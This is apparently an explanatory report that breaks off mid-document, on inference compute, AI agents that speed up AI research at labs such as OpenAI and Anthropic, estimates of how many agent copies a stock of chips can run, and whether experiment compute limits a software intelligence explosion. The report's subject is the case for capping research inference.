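# Inference compute, automated AI research and the case for capping it

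## What is inference compute, and why does it matter for AI research?

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, rather than to train it. Chips in a data centre perform inference when someone asks a chatbot a question or a company leaves a coding agent working overnight. Policy has mostly focused on training compute. It tracked models' abilities fairly well, so regulators could use it as a rough proxy for which models deserved attention (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*).

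That proxy is a poor guide to a newer use of models, which is to do AI research. A company that can run ten thousand copies of a competent research agent has something like ten thousand extra staff, and that number depends on the chips available to run them. This raises the question of whether governments or companies should cap this use. The public debate about pacing, meaning deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities, goes back at least to 2023, and by 2026 it included the use of AI in AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

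### Weights, tokens and operations

A large language model is a fairly short program attached to a very long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters). Training sets the weights, and inference uses them without changing them, so a company can load the same weights onto many machines and run many copies at once, each on its own task.

Models process text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce each token, the chips make one pass through the model's weights, called a forward pass. They then add the new token to the text and repeat the process, so a thousand-token answer takes about a thousand passes.

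Engineers measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximations. For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, plus an amount for attending to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or about 6ND for a run over D tokens.

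Training a model takes about as much computation as generating three times as many tokens as its training text contains. For example, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating each output token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the computation used for training could instead generate about 30 trillion tokens. Training also happens largely once, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's figure that inference used 60% of the company's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, before chatbots had a mass market.

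### Chips and how to count them

AI chips are processors built to do many such operations in parallel. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100. NVIDIA (2023) lists its peak speed for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, assuming the chip can skip many zeros. Without that assumption, the peak is about half as high, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the illustrative training run above in a week, though real runs fall well short of peak speed.

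Companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, converts by peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It cautions that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Memory speed more often limits inference, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights for every pass. Two chips with the same H100-equivalent rating may therefore run quite different numbers of copies of a model.

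Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI uses this computing power for research and training, and to serve around one billion users. The chips that train a model can start running it as soon as training ends.

### Where training shades into running

Ord divides the making and use of a model into pretraining, post-training and deployment. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training refines the model, and in deployment it is used by customers or inside the company.

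Training and inference are easy to separate in pretraining but much less so afterwards, because much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The developer draws a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems, and runs the current model several times on each. Each attempt is called a rollout. A checker or another model scores the rollouts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The old rollouts then no longer show what the updated model would do, so the developer generates new ones and repeats the process. With 1,000 problems and eight attempts at each, one round takes 8,000 rollouts, and a training run has many rounds.

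Producing a rollout is inference, and production training frameworks hand the job to a dedicated inference engine, as *NgramRL* (2026) notes. Rollouts also take up much of the time in reinforcement learning, and their share grows when the model thinks for longer. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured it at 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could run to about 16,000 tokens, and above 95% when that limit was doubled. Gholipour and colleagues found a lower share in a smaller test, 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with longer ones.

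These are shares of time, and the shares of operations are different. On the approximations above, generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and training on it takes about 6, so if every generated token goes through the update once, rollouts account for only about a quarter of the arithmetic. They take most of the time because the chips must produce each answer token by token, and because chips that finish early often sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is done. Most of a reinforcement-learning run could therefore count as inference under a rule that measured chip-hours, but would count as training if the rule measured FLOP.

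Ord distinguishes inference at deployment from inference during training, and gives cases where inference during training has grown large. xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. OpenAI may have trained its o3 model partly on data that it generated by running an earlier model, o1, many times.

### What a research agent does all day

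An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop, with access to tools such as a command line, so that it can act on each result and continue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort the work of its research agents into six kinds: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running jobs, analysing results and communicating them. In practice, an agent mostly reads and changes code, launches experiments and reads the results.

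A small example shows how the computation is divided. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let a single agent work for about ten weeks on the design of an image-recognition model. People wrote the brief and stepped in at a few points, and the agent chose and ran the experiments, following the same routine for each one.

| Step | What happened | Computation |
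|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent went through its log of earlier attempts and, later in the project, published papers | Inference |
| Propose | It wrote down one change to try, with a reason | Inference |
| Build | It edited the code or settings and checked the size of the job | Inference |
| Run | The cluster trained the altered image model while the agent waited | Experiment compute |
| Interpret | The agent read the training log and compared the score with the best so far | Inference |
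| Keep or discard | It saved the change or undid it, then started again | Inference, very little |

Early on, for instance, the agent raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Accuracy rose from 93.00% to 93.77%, so the agent kept the change. It then reduced a penalty on large weights, but accuracy fell to 93.36%, so it undid that change.

Experiment compute is the computation used to test research ideas, including trial training runs but not the final training run of a model that a company releases. In this project, it far exceeded all other compute. The agent submitted about 150 jobs, which used about 2,400 GPU-hours (a GPU is a type of chip, such as the H100). Training and waiting in the cluster's queue took roughly 90% of the ten weeks, and the agent's own activity took the other 10%. This was partly because the researchers allowed only one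 experiment at a time, so that each result would have a single clear cause.

Inference can also cost more than the experiments. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaLab*, a system from the bank Morgan Stanley, had a team of agents run campaigns of 50 experiments on four H100s. In one campaign, every experiment trained a small language model for 20 minutes on one chip. The tokens for that campaign cost about $150 with one leading model and $200 with another. Nearly all were input, as the agents read 84 million and 117 million tokens respectively and wrote between 1 and 1.5 million. Fifty runs of 20 minutes take about 17 GPU-hours, which cost at most $50 at the cloud prices that Hogan and colleagues quote. The tokens therefore cost at least three times as much as the timed runs. However, the whole campaign occupied the machines for longer than those runs, and Hogan and colleagues estimate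 GPU costs of $100 to $600 per campaign across all their tasks. At the same prices, the Dublin project's 2,400 GPU-hours would cost $5,000 or more, while its tens of millions of tokens would cost perhaps $200. How much research depends on inference rather than experiments varies with the size of the experiments.

Experiments can also involve inference. Testing a model on a benchmark requires running it, and a trial of a new reinforcement-learning method consists largely of rollouts. An AI company's capabilities R&D compute is all the compute it uses to make its models more capable, including experiments, training, data generation and the agents that support all three.

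Both of these projects were AI research, but the researchers worked outside the companies whose models they used and bought access like any other customer. For the companies that sold it, this was customer inference, which serves outside users and businesses. Research inference is what an AI company uses internally to advance its own AI research. The two kinds of inference can use the same chips and software for the same task.

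### The argument for looking at inference

Proposals to cap research inference stem from worry about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates without more chips because AI is improving AI software. The term comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Software here means nearly everything except the hardware, including the model's design, its training methods and the tools around it. Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a fixed amount of computation yields.

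Forethought explains the mechanism with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling needs more papers. If it needs six, two researchers take three months, and if the one after that needs eighteen, four researchers take four and a half, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and if the pattern holds, each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In the model, the number of doublings grows without limit as the eighth month approaches, though in reality physical limits would stop them at some point. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling needs less or more than twice as much research as the last.

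The case for treating inference as the thing to limit then has four steps:

1. AI systems do the research that improves AI.
2. The number of AI researchers a company has depends on how much inference compute it gives them.
3. Better software yields more of these researchers from the same chips.
4. Limits on training runs do not touch any of this.

Both the ability of AI agents to do research and the number that could run at once are open to some doubt. OpenAI says its current agents can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But those copies would be equivalent to that many researchers only if each worked at a researcher's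 pace. Ord points out that if a model reaches a given level of ability by using 100 times more inference on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

It is less clear whether more researchers would speed up progress. Forethought notes that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of models may take months. It thinks there are plausible ways around both obstacles, because better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. OpenAI lists compute as a limit on its research that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A thousand agents that all need the same cluster could end up waiting in a queue.

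The claim about training limits holds best for existing rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and a developer's total does not rise when it runs another million copies of the finished model for research. A much stricter limit on training would constrain AI research more, because a new generation of models needs a large training run, although some software gains, such as more efficient ways to run a model or better tools around it, do not.

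## How much AI research is already done by running models?

AI agents now do much of the daily research work at the leading AI companies, and there is reasonable evidence that they speed it up. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from OpenAI. The share of the companies' compute that agents use is harder to establish, because no company is known to have published it.

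### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. It studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team also saw test results for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys.

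METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not hold for messier work.

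Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. That view is much harder to defend once unreleased internal models are included, but outsiders cannot test those models.

The pace can also rise because companies buy more chips and hire more people. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

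Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the cuts and give its overall conclusions. The public case therefore rests on the benchmark index, while METR's own view rests partly on evidence it could not publish. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

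Anthropic's statements changed over the same months. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the staff agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

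Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models. The statement is partly a forecast, so it is weaker evidence of what agents do today than METR's measurements.

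### What the agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

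These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent could manage, so they do not mean that agents do 46% of the research. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. In the six months before that report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

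Success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs models for users. That they are still poor at this work matters to the worry about a software intelligence explosion, because better serving code is one of the main ways to run more copies of a model, including the agents themselves, on the same chips.

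In September, Anthropic published a different kind of measure, which grades its research work on a scale from Epoch AI. On that scale, "AI leads" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Yang reports in *Claude Already "Leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work*, an article for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the lower grade of "AI collaborates". Claude did not work fully autonomously on any kind of work that Anthropic measured.

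OpenAI's agents do little of the planning. In the company's September breakdown, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, while research and infrastructure code, which was already the largest category in January, had grown since. That gap will matter more if experiments turn out to be the scarce input, because choosing them well would then be more important than writing code quickly.

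### How much of the compute goes to research inference?

Researchers' use of agents has grown very quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the list prices outside customers pay. By then, the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. In OpenAI's November report, the median had reached $2,400 a day.

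That figure allows a rough estimate of research inference as a share of all OpenAI's compute. If 2,000 researchers each used $2,400 of inference a day all year, the total would be about $1.75 billion. The headcount is an assumption, not an OpenAI figure. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, so research inference would be about 3.5% of it. With 1,000 researchers, the share would be about 1.75%.

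The largest of several possible errors in this estimate comes from using a median instead of an average. In August, when the median was $600, a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The top tenth therefore used at least $7,000 each, and the next 40% at least $600, so the average was at least $940, or about 1.6 times the median. It was probably much higher. Spending often follows a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of heavy users, and a lognormal curve fitted to the two August figures has an average about six times its median. The table applies both ratios to the later median of $2,400.

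| Assumed use per researcher | Yearly total for 2,000 researchers | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 on 250 working days | $1.2 billion | 2.4% |
| $2,400 every day | $1.75 billion | 3.5% |
| $3,760 every day (the lowest average that fits the August spread) | $2.7 billion | 5.5% |
| $15,000 every day (lognormal curve with the August spread) | $11 billion | 22% |

The last row is probably too high. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day for OpenAI's heaviest users in November. If that is near the maximum, the average cannot be close to $15,000. If $23,000 is the 90th percentile, the same kind of curve gives about 17% instead of 22%.

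List prices, by contrast, make the estimate too high. They include whatever margin OpenAI earns on outside sales, so the chips cost the company less than $2,400, and if they cost half that, every share in the table halves. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. On the other hand, its usage figures cover most but not all agent use, and a median per person may miss agents that run automatically and don't belong to anyone in particular.

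The $1.75 billion is also the autumn level of use extended over a full year. Use was far lower in January, so research inference will be a smaller share of compute over the whole of 2026 than the table suggests. Its share of capabilities R&D compute is larger than its share of all compute, because much of the $50 billion pays for serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. If that split held in 2026, 3.5% of all compute would be about 7% of R&D compute.

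Figures for Anthropic allow a second rough check. Yang reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at once in August. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 million. If each agent kept one H100-equivalent fully busy, the agents would use about 2.5% of those chips. If each needed four, they would use about 10%. Anthropic has added chips since the end of 2025, which would lower both percentages.

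The closest thing to a direct disclosure also comes from Anthropic. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research. Anthropic published these figures to show how much compute it devotes to safety, but they also limit how large the AI-driven part could have been. AI-driven safety work cannot use more compute than all safety work, so the AI-driven part took at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week. The actual share may have been well below half, and if it includes experiments that agents launched, inference for research used even less compute. Anthropic can apparently already separate AI-driven research from the rest.

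Running models has begun to speed up AI research while using what may be only a few percent of a company's compute. That share is unlikely to stay so small at the present rate of growth. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits trends to the value of researchers' usage at list prices, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 within about three months is roughly in line with that pace. Three more doublings would take agents from 3.5% to 28% of the 2026 budget, while OpenAI's computing power has been growing only about fourfold a year. Unless the growth in agent use slows soon, agents will start to take chips from experiments, training runs and paying customers.

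## How many AI researchers can a stock of chips run?

If agents will compete with experiments and customers for chips, it matters how many agents a given stock can run. A reasonable estimate is that 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventeenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could run enough agents to do the work of about 300,000 people. This estimate covers only the kinds of task that models can already do, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

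### From chips to copies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human AI researcher. They write the number of copies a company can run as:

copies = A × K ÷ c

K is the company's inference compute, c is the compute needed to run one copy, and A is the quality of its algorithms, or software efficiency. If we set A to 1 on the day the system arrives, the number of copies is the number of chips divided by the chips per copy. With 100,000 chips and half a chip per copy, the company can run 200,000 copies. If better software then raises A to 2, the same chips can run 400,000.

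Whitfill and Wu add the copies to the human staff to get the total research labour, so a company with 2,000 human researchers and 200,000 copies has the labour of 202,000 researchers. The figure of 200,000 copies assumes that all the inference compute goes to research. If only a tenth does, there are 20,000 copies.

No company publishes c, but people do measure how many tokens chips produce. A more practical version of the formula is:

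worker-equivalents = tokens per second the chips can serve ÷ tokens per second one worker-equivalent needs

A worker-equivalent here is enough AI output to match one person's eight-hour day. Chips run day and night, so one copy may produce more than one worker-equivalent in 24 hours, or less than one if it needs many tokens to finish a task.

### A worked count for 100,000 H100-equivalents

The calculation starts with how many tokens each chip can serve. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, by the AI hardware benchmarking firm SemiAnalysis, gives 74 tokens a second per H100 for DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese open-weight model. The February 2026 tests used requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and each user received 50 tokens a second.

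Newer hardware does much better on requests of the same size. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and adjusts the result to fit real benchmarks. It estimates that each rack produces 400,000 output tokens a second. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so this is about 2,200 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, or 30 times the DeepSeek figure.

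Research agents would get much less than that, because they work with long inputs such as code, logs and their own earlier steps. When Epoch AI raised the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, its estimate for the world's GB200 and similar chips fell from 20 billion output tokens a second to 500 million. The same fortyfold drop would leave about 55 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. This is probably too low for agents, since Epoch AI treated every request as new. An agent sends mostly the same text at each step, so the chips can store and reuse earlier calculations. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that more than 95% of the input in its set of coding-agent sessions was handled this way. On the other hand, the leading models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Kimi K2.6 costs, and Epoch AI thinks only part of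 the difference is profit margin. A round figure of 100 tokens a second per H100-equivalent seems fair for a frontier model doing agent work.

The second number is how many tokens it takes to do a person's daily work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates this in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second is based on software tasks from METR that take a person about an hour. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on these, which implies 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a full day. The task-based estimate is better here because it measures finished work. The geometric mean of its range is about 2.5 million tokens a day, or about 30 a second around the clock.

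If each H100-equivalent serves 100 tokens a second, 100,000 of them serve 10 million tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second per worker-equivalent, that is enough for about 330,000 worker-equivalents, each using about 0.3 of an H100-equivalent. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption changes by a factor of three and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Base case | Changed to | Worker-equivalents |
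|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second from each H100-equivalent | 100 | 33 | 110,000 |
| | 100 | 300 | 1 million |
| Tokens per second for each worker-equivalent | 30 | 90 | 110,000 |
| | 30 | 10 | 1 million |
| Share of the chips' time spent running agents | 100% | 33% | 110,000 |

The count falls to about 12,000 if all the unfavourable changes happen together, and rises to 3 million if both favourable ones do. Even this range may be too narrow, since the figures for tokens per task vary tenfold and those for throughput vary more.

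Using a chip's rated speed instead would give a much higher count. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. At 300 billion, a worker-equivalent producing 30 tokens a second needs about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or roughly 1% of an H100's peak speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would appear to support 11 million worker-equivalents. In practice, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and they must also process everything the agents read. Epoch AI assumes that chips serving OpenAI's users reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed.

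### How other counts compare

Epoch AI applied its two token estimates to OpenAI, which it thought had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in autumn 2025. It estimated that these could support 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. That is about 1.5 million workers per 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the base case above. The figure is higher partly because Epoch AI gave some weight to the human thinking speed, which means each worker needs much less compute. It also assumed about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent, based partly on ChatGPT traffic, where messages are short.

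*Compute as People*, by the blogger Casey Milkweed, estimates that an H100 can do an expert's hour of work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already solve. At that rate, 100,000 H100s running all day would do the work of 600,000 people working eight-hour days. A much older approach divides the chips' speed by that of the human brain, often put at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI calculates that, by this method, OpenAI's chips would equal only about 100,000 workers, or about 20,000 per 100,000 H100-equivalents. The brain comparison has little to do with how many tokens a model needs to fix a bug, so it deserves less weight than the others.

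01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the worldwide number of digital employees at 6.8 million. One of its methods starts from revenue instead of a fixed number of chips. It divides about $90 billion of annual AI revenue by the cost of each worker's tokens, so it measures what customers pay for, not what the hardware could do. The post allows each worker 57.6 million output tokens a month, which averages 22 a second, fairly close to the 30 used above.

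Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of memory-chip shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many AI chips could be built, then multiplied by the number of agents each can run. They estimated that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models. Running without breaks, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which takes less compute to run. Li and Bye count hours rather than finished work, so an agent that spends a night on a failed approach counts as much as one that succeeds.

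### Many copies or fast copies

The same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. SemiAnalysis measured this on an H100 running Llama 3.3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. The last column below is the total output divided by the speed of each copy.

| Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second from the chip | Copies per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1,848 | 49 |
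| 58 | 1,171 | 20 |
| 78 | 877 | 11 |

Doubling the speed of each copy cuts the chip's total output by about half, so the number of copies falls by more than three-quarters. A chip serving many copies at once reads the weights from memory once per round for all of them, but each round takes longer, so every copy runs more slowly. In Epoch AI's model of the GB200 rack, before the adjustment to benchmarks, total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users, and any more only slow the others down. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the limit is about 130.

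A company may still want fast copies, because much research is a chain of steps in which each depends on the last, and a hundred slow researchers can't finish a chain a hundred times sooner than one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that full automation of AI research replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies the research labour by 900.

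Both figures of 30 come from Forethought's definition of "full automation", not from measurement. The term could mean anything from replacing each person with one slightly better AI system to replacing them with a million far better ones, and Forethought thought it most important to choose one meaning and keep to it. Five AI researchers whose estimates of the resulting speed-up it cites were given the same definition. In Forethought's simple model of research, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and making each researcher 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined factor of about 15. On the same assumptions, 900 times as many researchers at human speed would make progress less than 8 times as fast.

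A rough check suggests that the numbers are physically plausible for a large AI company. A company with 1,000 human researchers would need 30,000 copies. If humans think at about 8 tokens a second, as Epoch AI's figure implies, each copy must produce about 250 tokens a second, and all the copies together 7.5 million. The 100,000 H100-equivalents in the worked example serve 10 million tokens a second, but they would serve fewer at such a high speed per copy, so the company would need more chips or ones designed for fast inference. For this reason, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes mostly specialised chips. Its leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed at the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing resources.

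In the base case, a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person would work only about three times as fast. At 250 tokens a second, it would take nearly three hours to produce the 2.5 million tokens that a day's tasks need. To do the day's work in a thirtieth of the time, it would have to produce about 2,600 tokens a second or use far fewer tokens.

### Why the count grows without new chips

In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the number of copies is proportional to software efficiency, A, so doubling A doubles the number of copies that the same hardware can run. Many ordinary engineering improvements raise A. Engineers can store the weights at lower precision, train a small model to imitate a large one, or send easy tasks to a cheaper model. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies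 total output by 1.6 to 2, so a company running 100,000 copies without it could run at least 160,000 after adopting it. A limit on inference compute would hold K fixed but would not stop A from rising.

Forethought illustrates how far software progress might increase the number and speed of AI researchers a company can run without buying more chips. Its example starts with 30,000 copies at the level of top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, and ends with 30 million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 120 times human speed. It assumes that software alone delivers six years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. Effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, has grown about tenfold a year, so six years' worth is a million-fold gain. Forethought then uses an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that such a gain might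 yield 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast and much more capable.

The scenario assumes AI that can already replace every human researcher, and it allows no pauses for safety checks or for people to understand what is happening. It is not a forecast that the copies will exist. Forethought's model gives about a 60% chance that software progress would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the specific numbers.

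Chips are also becoming better suited to running agents, which the usual units don't capture. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a page of data and analysis updated in November 2026, the world's capacity for agent inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6 times. The average H100-equivalent could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier, even with no change in the models.

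### Better copies are different from more copies

Whitfill and Wu's formula gives the number of copies but not how good each one is. To conclude that growth in A also makes the copies smarter, they must separately assume that intelligence rises with effective training compute. A better model may also be larger, which raises c. SemiAnalysis's *Running MiniMax M3 on H100* found that an H100 serving users at 50 tokens a second produces 15 times as many tokens with MiniMax M3 as with DeepSeek R1. A company with a fixed number of chips often has to choose between many copies of a small model and a few copies of a large one.

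Forethought converts improvements in the quality of AI researchers into an equivalent number of extra copies. It counts software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when the copies improve enough to speed up research as much as doubling their number would. It estimates that doubling training efficiency and using the gain to build a better model speeds up research about as much as having four times as many copies. The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of small machine-learning experiments and studies of how productivity varies between people, and Forethought calls the conversion speculative.

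The conversion works poorly at the extremes. Epoch AI notes that today's models cannot do some tasks however much inference they use, so running more copies does not help with those. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. He expects developers to make copies more varied over time, perhaps more varied than human teams, and points out that copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But if all 330,000 worker-equivalents in the example favour the same wrong idea, the company will use its compute to repeat one mistake.

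## Do more AI researchers speed up progress, or do experiments set the limit?

Adding AI researchers would almost certainly speed up AI progress, but probably by much less than the increase in their number, because research also takes computation for experiments. Whether a cap on research inference would work depends on how tightly experiments limit progress. Removing AI copies would slow a company that has too few researchers to make good use of its chips, but removing half of them would change little if thousands were already waiting for the same cluster.

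Nobody has measured well whether more researchers would speed up AI progress or experiments set the limit. The evidence suggests that the first large increases in research labour would speed up progress under almost any assumption, while later ones might add very little.

### A formula for research

Whitfill and Wu feed their count of copies into a production function, an equation that economists use to relate inputs to output:

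speed of software progress = θ × A^φ × F(E, L)^λ

A is software efficiency, E is experiment compute, and L is research labour (the human staff plus the copies). F combines E and L into research effort. θ only sets the units.

φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When it is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so a constant amount of effort yields a smaller percentage gain each year. λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the effort, because people working side by side duplicate some of one another's work.

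Better software raises L, since the same chips can then run more copies. E stays the same unless the company buys more chips or takes them from other uses. Whether a fixed E holds back progress depends on how F combines L and E.

### Substitutes, complements and the case in between

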